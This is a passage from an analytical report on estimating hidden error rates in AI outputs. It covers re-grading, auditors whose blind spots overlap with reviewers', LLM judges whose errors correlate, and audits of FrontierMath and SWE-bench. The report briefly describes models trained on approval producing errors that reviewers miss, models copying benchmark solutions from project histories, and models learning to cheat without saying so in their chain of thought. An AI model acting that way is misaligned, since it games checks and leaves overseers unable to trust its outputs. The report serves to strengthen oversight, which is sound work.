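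The 24% is therefore better evidence about the critic's claims than about the answers, since roughly three in four claims did not lead the contractor to a serious problem. The contractors could also see the critique, and nobody re-checked the answers in which the critic found nothing. The 6% is closer to an estimate of the residual rate. If those low ratings were deserved, it is a lower bound, because the second contractor could miss the same problems as the first.

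### Sample size, and what it means to find nothing

Sampling adds random error. Suppose the second grader in the worked example re-grades 300 of the 862 approved outputs before training and finds 9 errors, the expected number. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%, which doesn't include the true error rate of 7.2%. A larger sample would narrow the interval around 3.0%, leaving its upper end even further below the true rate.

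Lawyers use the term "elusion testing" for checking a sample of the discarded documents for relevant ones. According to a court official's description reported by the law firm Sidley, the sample typically has 1,000 to 2,400 documents, calculated for a margin of error of 2%. Grossman and Cormack object that this margin means two percentage points of the whole collection, which is useless when the quantity being estimated is itself around 2%. The interval depends on the result, and for 48 relevant documents in a sample of 2,400 it runs from 1.48% to 2.65%.

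When the grader finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share r of outputs that contain an error the grader would report. The chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the grader finds no errors in 100 checks, we can be 95% confident that r is below about 3%. Supporting a claim that r is below 0.5% takes about 600 checks with no errors found. For no errors in a sample of 2,400, Grossman and Cormack give an interval from 0 to 0.15%. This is slightly wider than the rule's 0.125% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

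The rule limits only the rate of errors that the grader would report. After substitution in the worked example, a grader who checks 100 approved outputs has about a 40% chance of finding no errors. The rule then gives a limit of 3%, although 6.6% of the outputs are wrong. A limit on all errors would be 3/n divided by the grader's recall on the remaining errors. At 13% recall, that limit is about 22%, but outside the example the recall is unknown. If all the remaining errors were undetectable, finding none would set no limit on their rate.

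In Kwon's study, a second model judged 40 of the reviewers' claims again and agreed with the first model on all 40. The first model had accepted at least 32 of them. Kwon puts the 95% upper limit on disagreement at about 7%, and describes the result as a second model's agreement rather than verification, because the two models may make the same mistakes. The first model had judged at most 0.5% of the claims from any version of Kwon's own pipeline to be false, and Kwon notes that 40 checks are too few to confirm a rate that small.

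The rule also requires the checks to be independent. The first model judged none of the 178 claims from one version of Kwon's pipeline to be false, which would give an upper limit of about 2%. Kwon refuses to use that limit because the claims concerned only eight programs, each reviewed three times. If the first model misunderstood one program, it could misjudge every claim about that program. At the extreme, if all the claims about a program are right or wrong together, there are only eight checks, and the exact 95% limit is 31%. Re-grading twenty answers from one long conversation, or ten changes to the same file, raises the same problem.

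### Errors that aren't there

So far the second grader has been too lenient. A grader who reports errors that don't exist pushes the estimate the other way:

reported rate = residual error rate × recall on the approved errors + (1 − residual error rate) × false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the grader marks wrong. When few outputs are wrong, the second term can easily be larger than the first. Suppose the grader in the worked example also marks 5% of correct outputs wrong. After substitution, 910 of the approved outputs are correct, so the grader marks 45.5 of them wrong, along with 8.6 outputs that really are wrong. The reported error rate is 5.6%, not far from the true 6.6%, but five in six of the reported errors are false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the reported rate would be 10.2%, which is above the true rate and so not a lower bound.

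Making the grader stricter doesn't solve this. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented problems. Their models invented far more problems than people did.

Two graders can disagree without either being mistaken. Grossman and Cormack report that when two competent teams independently judge the same documents for relevance, the second team agrees with only about 70% of the first team's "relevant" labels. They attribute this to the subjectivity of relevance, not to poor work. Where correctness is also a matter of judgement, the error rate found by re-grading partly reflects differences between graders.

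Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error before it counts. Grossman and Cormack suggest settling disagreements by a majority vote of three or more reviewers, though they say this rarely happens in practice. A majority vote makes it harder to find errors that reviewers tend to miss. If three graders judge separately and each has a 90% chance of catching an error, a majority catches it 97% of the time. If each has only a 10% chance, a majority catches it less than 3% of the time, which is worse than one grader alone. Letting any one of the three report an error, then checking the report against evidence, gives a 27% chance of catching it.

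Confirmation can also make the estimate too low. A confirmer who shares the first reviewer's blind spot may dismiss a correct error report because the output looks fine, and this is most likely for the errors that training on approval has favoured. Where possible, a test or source document should decide whether a report is correct. Even perfect confirmation only removes false reports and can't add errors the grader missed, so the estimate is still a lower bound, apart from chance variation in the sample.

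### Where a second grading of the same strength still helps

Re-grading works well on errors that the first reviewer could have caught but didn't. Suppose that in the worked example, before training, the first reviewer approves a fifth of the outputs without reading them. The true residual error rate rises from 7.2% to 10.1%, and the rate from re-grading rises from 3.0% to 5.4%. The re-grading estimate is still far too low, but the second grader detects more than four fifths of the increase. The undetectable errors are present in both cases, so they largely cancel out when the rates are compared.

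The same reasoning applies to tired reviewers. If outputs reach reviewers in random order and the second grading finds a higher error rate among those approved late in the day, that suggests fatigue, because the model made the same kinds of errors in the morning. A manager can compare reviewers with each other in the same way. The contractors who rated critiques for McAleese and colleagues had a similar check on their work, in which a more experienced person reviewed random tasks, a median of 14% of each contractor's total. The reasoning doesn't hold for comparisons between versions of a model, because training changes which errors there are to find.

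Graders of the same strength can find errors that the first reviewers had no chance of catching only when the guidelines have changed. If the old guidelines never mentioned outdated citations, reviewers who followed them would have approved every one, and the same people may find them easily under new guidelines. The re-graded error rate then rises even though the model and the outputs are the same. To compare the new rate with an earlier one, the team has to grade the earlier sample again under the new guidelines.

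## Adding an independent auditor

In the worked example, a second grader with the same abilities as the first reviewer found only 8.6 of the 64.2 errors that got past review after substitution. An auditor, a person or system that checks outputs after the reviewers approve them, can do better only by catching errors that the reviewers miss. Calling the auditor independent doesn't guarantee this, because the word can refer to three different properties.

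### What "independent" can mean

| Property of the auditor | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A different person, model or organisation | Reviewers who are tired, defend their own work or gain from approval | The auditor may miss the same errors |
| Different blind spots | Errors that every reviewer misses | If the developer trains on the findings, errors collect where the auditor can't see them |
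| No influence on training | The model can't learn which errors get past the auditor | The auditor may share blind spots with reviewers who did influence training |

Recent arrangements between AI companies and outside auditors mainly provide organisational independence. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the two companies ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Terms like these protect an auditor from pressure, but they don't determine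 whether the developer may train on the outputs the auditor flags, or whether the auditor sees errors that the company's own reviewers miss.

Keeping an auditor out of training isn't enough either, because a model that has learned to get errors past its reviewers will also get them past an auditor with the same blind spots.

### Errors that both detectors miss

Write q1 for the share of errors the reviewer misses and q2 for the share the auditor misses. Then:

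share of errors both miss = q1 × q2 + covariance of the two misses

The covariance is positive when the auditor is more likely to miss an error that the reviewer missed than one the reviewer caught. It equals the correlation between their misses multiplied by √(q1(1 − q1)) × √(q2(1 − q2)).

If the reviewer and the auditor each miss 20% of errors and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 4%. Each one's misses have a standard deviation of 0.4, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 percentage points, and both miss 12%. The auditor still catches 80% of all errors, but only 40% of those the reviewer missed. With a correlation of 1, the auditor finds nothing new. The correlation can also be negative, and would be −0.25 if the auditor caught everything the reviewer missed.

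In the worked example, which uses invented expected counts, each of the two reviewers misses 31% of errors before training. If their misses were independent, both would miss 9.6% of errors. The covariance adds 8.5 percentage points, so both miss 18.1%, or 36.2 of 200 errors. The correlation between their misses rises from 0.40 before training to 0.53 after substitution, although neither reviewer has changed. An overlap measured before training therefore becomes outdated, as recall does.

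### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting program takes the majority's answer. The method relies on the teams' programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

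Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. According to the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million automated tests, and the results ruled out, at the 99% confidence level, that the versions failed independently of one another. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

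Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. The experiment used only one programming problem, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others, but it does show that people working separately can still fail in the same places. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the idea has returned now that language models write programs cheaply.

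### Shared errors among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
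| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Unrelated models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because one wrong option may tempt them all. For an auditor, though, the reason for a shared mistake matters less than the fact that it is shared. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models from different companies can also be near-copies of each other. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

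Shared mistakes lead a model acting as a judge to approve wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 difficult questions. The judges decided whether free-text answers were right without seeing the solutions. The researchers separately used multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each judge was to each model, adjusting for the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracies. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since the stronger models resembled the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

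In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, although the small model had got only 41% right in multiple-choice form. The same judge marked 67% of a Llama model's answers correct, although the Llama model had done better than the small Qwen model in multiple-choice form, with 51% right. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

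*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even higher correlations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known, and the correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. However, Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and because the models share the outcome, their errors can be correlated even if they share no mistaken belief. For example, two forecasters who put every question at 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The study is therefore better evidence that a second model adds little to a forecast than that two models would miss the same faults in a piece of work.

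*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tests judges on a task closer to the auditor's. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each chose the better answer in 400 pairs with known labels. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs at this correlation, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second judge would therefore repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

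The same study found a correlation of only 0.07 between errors by leading models and errors by smaller open models, which were wrong on 34% of pairs. By the formula, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on roughly 3.6% of pairs, less often than two leading models. So a much weaker auditor can catch more of a strong reviewer's mistakes than another strong one. But it would also wrongly dispute about 30 of every 100 verdicts, compared with 3 for a second leading model, and somebody would have to settle each dispute.

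An auditor from a different model family doesn't reliably make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measured how far judges' errors overlap beyond chance, on a scale where 1 means identical errors. A Qwen model and a Gemma model scored 0.78, while two Qwen models of different sizes scored 0.52. Replacing the fact-checking system's Qwen auditor with the Gemma model did not make the auditor's verdicts more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, a decision model. *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that many errors missed by a judge using one frontier model were also missed by a judge using another.

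### Whether different flags mean different errors

Other results from 2026 seem to point the opposite way. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 70 machine learning papers with the combined reviews of three AI systems. On average, the people and the AI systems commented on the same 7.2 paragraphs per paper, the people alone on another 9.0 and the AI systems alone on another 14.7. Two capture–recapture lists with so little overlap would suggest many missed errors.

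A flagged passage doesn't necessarily contain an error, though, and nobody checked which comments were right. The people wrote 80% of the comments about matters such as novelty and scope, which aren't errors in the sense of a wrong output. Many of the AI comments may have been false alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues put one of the systems online, an AI judge classified 39% of the comments users had voted down as false positives. If most of the comments made by only one side were mistakes or matters of taste, the two sides could flag different passages and still miss the same errors.

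The same study also planted errors, so the misses could be counted. The best of six models caught 71.6% of the planted errors and the six together caught 83.3%, so the models find partly different errors. But their separate recalls, from 33% to 72%, imply that they would together have missed only 0.7% if they had missed errors independently, rather than the 16.7% they did miss. Some of the missed errors may not have been errors, since a manual check of 40 planted ones found two that weren't and five that were doubtful.

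*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives the counts needed for the formula. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, and planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4 and a fresh session of Claude both reviewed them.

| Of 150 planted errors | Observed | Expected if the reviews were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude | 56 | 56 |
| Found by GPT-5.4 | 64 | 64 |
| Found by both | 35 | 24 |
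| Missed by both | 65 | 54 |

The correlation between the misses is 0.31. Using a different model helped. Two reviews by Claude found 64 errors between them, while one review by each model found 85. The two-reviewer capture–recapture formula would still have estimated only 56 × 64 / 35 = 102 errors, including 17 that both reviewers missed.

The benefit may also come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model. On the pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A program matched comments to errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand. The Claude reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs.

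*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a reviewer from another model family that improved answers more than self-review did but caught fewer errors, which made it less useful for counting them. A small Gemini model solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed the solutions and the Gemini model revised the rejected ones, the number of correct answers rose to 64. Self-review raised it to only 58, a gain that could be due to chance. The outside reviewer rejected 1 of the 52 correct answers, compared with 18 for self-review, but it caught only 27 of the 48 wrong ones, compared with 41. It caught fewer partly because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted those as approvals.

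A low overlap between judges' mistakes can be similarly misleading. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. One reason was that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks, often treating optional conditions as requirements. A strict judge makes mostly false rejections and a lenient one mostly false approvals, so their mistakes can overlap little even if the lenient judge misses every error that the strict one misses.

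*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends directly measuring how often the reviewer and the proposed auditor miss the same errors. Both can judge the same outputs from the current model on tasks with known answers, and the overlap is the number of wrong outputs that both approve. Two detectors that each miss 20% of 100 wrong outputs would both approve about 4 of them if their misses were uncorrelated and about 12 at a correlation of 0.5. Most samples of this size would show the difference. The measured overlap covers the kinds of error that occur on tasks with known answers, which may not be the kinds that matter most elsewhere.

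### When the auditor's findings enter training

Suppose an auditor has blind spots that differ from the reviewer's. In the worked example after substitution, the model makes 90 errors per 1,000 outputs, 48 of which the reviewer can't detect. The auditor can't detect 8 of those 48 either, but it has a 60% chance of catching each of the other 82 errors. The correlation between the reviewer's misses and the auditor's is just 0.07.

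This auditor makes the estimate much more accurate. It checks everything the reviewer approved and finds 33.7 of the 64.2 errors in those outputs. It also catches 60% of the outputs that the reviewer rejected. Dividing 33.7 by 0.6 gives an estimate of 56.2 errors, or a residual error rate of 5.8%, compared with a true rate of 6.6%. The same method gave 1.3% when the second grader was like the first reviewer.

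The developer now has a list of errors that the reviewer missed and would probably want to train on them. If it does, the auditor becomes one more reviewer. An error that the reviewer catches with probability p and the auditor with probability a survives a round with probability (1 − p)(1 − a), so training removes the errors that either can catch and leaves the 8 that neither can. The table compares one further round of training on the reviewer's verdicts alone with one on both the reviewer's and the auditor's verdicts. In the last column, a fifth of the errors caught in the round become undetectable to both, about the same share as in the earlier substitution example.

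| Per 1,000 outputs | Before this round | Reviewer only, filtering | Reviewer and auditor, filtering | Reviewer and auditor, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 90 | 64.2 | 30.5 | 42.4 |
| Errors the reviewer lets through | 64.2 | 55.6 | 27.0 | 39.0 |
| True residual error rate | 6.6% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Rate estimated with the auditor | 5.8% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Errors let through that the estimate includes | 88% | 86% | 70% | 49% |

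Training on the auditor's findings improves the outputs but makes the estimate less accurate. If the developer had set a limit of 2.5%, the model trained on both sets of verdicts would pass the audit in either case, even though its true rate is above the limit.

The findings can also affect the model indirectly. Reviewers may read the audit report and start rejecting the errors it describes, and the developer then trains on their new verdicts. A developer may also train several versions of a model and release the one with the best audit score. Training on a random half of the findings and keeping the other half secret doesn't solve the problem, because the model still learns to avoid the kinds of error that this auditor catches. The secret half then no longer represents the errors that remain.

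### Keeping a detector out of training

Some developers already try to protect one source of evidence in this way. Many language models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this text may contain information that training has rewarded the model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. The monitor keeps this advantage only if training doesn't reward or penalise the reasoning directly. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can learn to cheat without mentioning it.

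Such a separation recently failed at OpenAI. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders, the models whose scores help set the reward, had accidentally read the chain of thought in some reinforcement learning runs for its recent models. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now measures, during training and before release, how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Anyone who relies on a detector staying outside training should ask for the same kind of check, because a statement of intent would not have revealed the accident.

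The most direct way to protect an auditor is to let its findings decide whether the developer may use or release a model, but not how to train it. OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation that its Astra model had to pass before wider use inside the company. If the developer responds to a failure by training a little more and resubmitting until the model passes, it is still using the audit to select models. If a model that ought to fail has an independent 10% chance of passing each audit, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one in ten attempts. Limiting the number of attempts, or counting every failed attempt in the final estimate, reduces this problem.

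An auditor who reports only pass or fail, or only an error rate, gives a developer far less to train on than one who provides each wrong output with an explanation. Without those details, the developer can't check whether the auditor's findings are right, so a third party has to confirm them against evidence. The auditor can still publish the method and the error rate while withholding the flagged outputs from the team that trains the model.

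Developers can also hold some auditors in reserve, as researchers do with a test set they use only once. Suppose a reserve auditor in the worked example catches 60% of every kind of error, including those the first auditor can't detect. After the model is trained on the first auditor's findings, the reserve auditor would estimate the residual error rate correctly, at 2.7% under filtering or 3.9% under substitution. Once the reserve auditor's findings are also used in training, developers need another auditor for the next estimate.

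Rotating auditors makes independent estimates routine. Each auditor produces an estimate before passing its findings to the developer for training, and then a new auditor takes over. The developer still corrects most of the errors, but later, and each estimate comes from an auditor that has not yet influenced the model.

This approach is limited by the supply of auditors that differ from one another. Hossain and colleagues calculated that six leading models used as judges provided only as much information as 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. Rotating through leading models may therefore help for only one or two turns. People with a different professional background, automatic tests and weaker models with different habits may add more useful turns, provided that somebody measures how much the auditors overlap.

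### The cost of errors left uncorrected

Keeping the auditor out of training leaves more errors in the outputs. In the table, training on the reviewer's verdicts alone leaves 55.6 errors per 1,000 outputs after review, and adding the auditor's verdicts leaves 27.0. The developer therefore lets through about 29 extra errors per 1,000 to keep the estimate accurate, or about 17 if training on the auditor's findings causes substitution. The developer can remove some of these errors by fixing the outputs that the auditor flagged, but only among the outputs the auditor has read, and the model will make the same errors in the next batch.

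Whether to keep the auditor's findings out of training depends on what the estimate is for. If a person will check every output again before using it, training on the findings is usually better, because fewer errors reach that person. If people will use the estimate to decide whether a model gets access to sensitive systems, an auditor kept out of training is more valuable, because an estimate that is far too low can do more damage than the errors that training would have removed.

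Some errors are too harmful to leave uncorrected, even if correcting them makes the estimate less reliable. A developer who learns that a model recommends a dangerous drug combination should train it to stop. The auditor's recall on that type of error is then of little use for estimating how many remain, so the next estimate for that type needs a different auditor. The original auditor may still be useful for other types of error, unless the training also changed how the model makes them.

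## Adding a stronger auditor

The independent auditor in the worked example could see errors that the reviewer couldn't, but it was worse than the reviewer at catching easy ones. A stronger auditor is at least as likely as the reviewer to catch any given error, and more likely to catch some. It doesn't have to be independent of the reviewer. For example, it could be the same reviewer given a day instead of ten minutes.

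### What makes an audit stronger

| What the audit adds | Errors it makes detectable | Errors it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Errors the reviewer would have recognised but didn't get to | Errors that look right however long somebody looks |
| Domain experts | Errors that take specialist knowledge to see | Mistaken beliefs that the whole field shares |
| Running the code | Wrong results on the inputs tried | Wrong results on other inputs, and code that does the wrong task well |
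| Critic models | Errors that take patience to find in long outputs | Errors that the critic would make itself |
| Formal proof checking | Every invalid step in a proof | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Waiting for outcomes | Errors that cause a visible failure | Errors that nobody notices, or notices only after the harm |

An auditor often needs both time and expertise. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer with half an hour can judge whether such a problem is clearly worded, but can hardly tell whether its official answer is right.

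Experts can also share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. A second physicist of the time would have approved a paper that assumed it. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

Running the code gives a result instead of an opinion, but doesn't show how the model arrived at its solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis dropped one coding benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The copied code may well be correct, but its pass rate is a poor guide to a model's error rate on new problems. Critic models have found problems in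 answers that contractors had rated flawless, but they can share blind spots with the model that wrote the output.

Formal proof checking comes closest to a complete check. An author writes the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. The program can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. For the 68 problems in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, 50 formal statements came from an existing Google project and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch AI reviewed those 18 but warns that errors may remain, because its staff aren't Lean experts. The risk is greater when one model writes both the statement and the proof. If training rewards every proof the checker accepts, proving a statement that is easier than intended gets the same reward as proving the right one.

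In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, some with Lean proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that three were soon withdrawn, none of which had Lean proofs. That fits the idea that proof checking removes a class of errors, although the withdrawals reflect only what people noticed in the first days.

Waiting for outcomes can expose errors that no reader would find. Bowkis and colleagues credit much of the progress in physics to this kind of correction, but think it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify.

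### The worked example with a stronger auditor

Suppose an auditor checks every approved output and raises no false alarms. It catches every easy error, 90% of the hard ones and half of those the reviewer can't detect. As before, the figures are invented expected counts.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After filtering | After substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among approved outputs | 62 | 36.2 | 64.2 |
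| Found by a second grader of the reviewer's strength | 25.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Found by the stronger auditor | 49 | 24.7 | 38.7 |
| Rate measured by the second grader | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Rate measured by the stronger auditor | 5.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| True residual error rate | 7.2% | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Stronger auditor's rate divided by second grader's | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Extra errors the stronger auditor finds | 23.2 | 16.1 | 30.1 |

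The stronger auditor's estimate is much closer to the true value, but it is still a lower bound. The auditor misses 13 errors before training and 25.5 after substitution, 24 of which the reviewer can't detect either. Its estimates also overstate the improvement, because the measured rate falls by 30% with substitution while the true rate falls by 8%.

A team can't observe the true error rate, but it can compare the rates measured with the second grader and with the stronger auditor. The ratio between them grows from 1.9 to 4.5 because the second grader mostly finds the kinds of error that the reviewer also catches, many of which training has removed, while the stronger auditor also finds some of the errors that training left in place or added. A growing ratio is therefore a warning that more of the remaining errors are ones the reviewers miss.

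The ratio also rises with filtering, to 2.9, so a higher ratio alone doesn't show that the model has started to make new errors. The number of extra errors the stronger auditor finds per 1,000 outputs produced is more informative. Filtering only removes errors, so this number can't rise if the auditor is at least as good as the second grader on every error. In the example, it falls from 23.2 to 16.1 with filtering and rises to 30.1 with substitution. If the tasks and the graders are the same, a rise too large to be chance means that the model now makes errors it didn't make before.

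The comparison needs a large sample. If a team checks 300 approved outputs after substitution, the stronger auditor should find about 12 errors and the second grader fewer than 3. In about 7% of such samples the second grader would find none, so the team couldn't calculate a ratio.

A steady ratio is only weakly reassuring. Suppose the auditor catches all the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones, but none of the errors the reviewer can't detect. The ratio is then 1.5 before training and 1.7 after substitution. Few teams would notice that change, even though undetectable errors have more than doubled. The ratio also stops being a useful warning if the developer trains on the auditor's findings.

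The assumption that the auditor catches half of the reviewer's undetectable errors can mean two things. Each of the 48 errors after substitution might have a 50% chance of being caught, or the auditor might always catch the same 24 and never the others. One audit gives 4.0% in both cases. A second audit of the same strength would find about 12 of the remaining 24 in the first case and none in the second. If two such audits find exactly the same errors of this kind, nobody can tell from their findings whether more are left.

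### Benchmarks that passed review and failed a closer check

Benchmarks show how much a stronger check can find in approved material, because experts approve each problem and others may later re-examine it.

Before 2026, the known errors in FrontierMath were those that people had happened to notice or report. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In January 2026 it corrected two of the hardest problems, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In one of them, the automatic grader had marked correct answers from five model versions as wrong.

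Epoch AI then reviewed the whole set with the help of AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. In the new version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. This share may be higher than the first because people found more errors, or because it includes errors that weren't fatal.

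SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. Three engineers per task had reviewed 1,699 candidates to weed out unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. This review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for extra features, such as fixes for three problems when the task described only one.

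Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a successor that it had recommended in the first report. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. Two groups then examined only the flagged tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, called 200 of them broken, and engineers, five to each task, called 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

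| | FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 350 | 500 | 731 |
| Sample for the closer check | Whole set, with AI help | 138 that one model often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Found faulty | 147 | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the sample | 42% | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 42% | At least 16.4% | At least 27.4% or 34.1% |

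The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. The audit covered tasks that a model often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are one reason a model fails. If the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. If some weren't, the share would be higher, but the audit can't show by how much.

The same choice leaves out some kinds of fault. A task whose tests are too lenient is easy to pass, so it rarely appears in a sample of failures. A model may also pass a flawed task from memory. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible, and that the model's reasoning on one of them drew on the software's release notes. On SWE-bench Pro, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

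The SWE-bench Pro percentages assume that none of the 445 unflagged tasks is broken. If a tenth of them were, the engineers' 34.1% would become about 40%. The 34.1% could also be too high, because the engineers saw only flagged tasks and so had reason to expect a fault. Forming their own view before reading the filter's analysis helps, but without unflagged tasks in the mix, the audit doesn't show how often they would call a sound task broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a programmer who audited the whole set called 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That figure covers ambiguous descriptions and over-strict tests, so the two audits measured different things.

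The agents and the engineers differed most on lenient tests. These were the engineers' most common choice of main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' in 4.1%. Judging that a test is too lenient means thinking of a wrong solution that would pass it, which is harder than seeing a correct solution fail. Without ground truth, though, nobody knows how many of the engineers' extra findings were right.

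These cases show the effect of a stronger check but not the effect of training, because no developer had trained a model to write problems those reviewers would approve. The faults were ordinary oversights by capable people, and a closer check still found them in a sixth to two fifths of each set.

OpenAI also observes that such faults have recently become easier to find, because models can inspect tasks in more depth. A team that keeps its approved outputs can therefore audit an old batch again with better tools and learn how far its old estimate fell short. The shortfall can guide the next estimate only if the current model makes similar errors.

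### Ground truth on a random sample

Each of these audits misses the errors that its auditor can't see. Checking against ground truth is the exception, because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing the error. Ground truth may be the known answer to a problem, a complete set of tests or a measured outcome.

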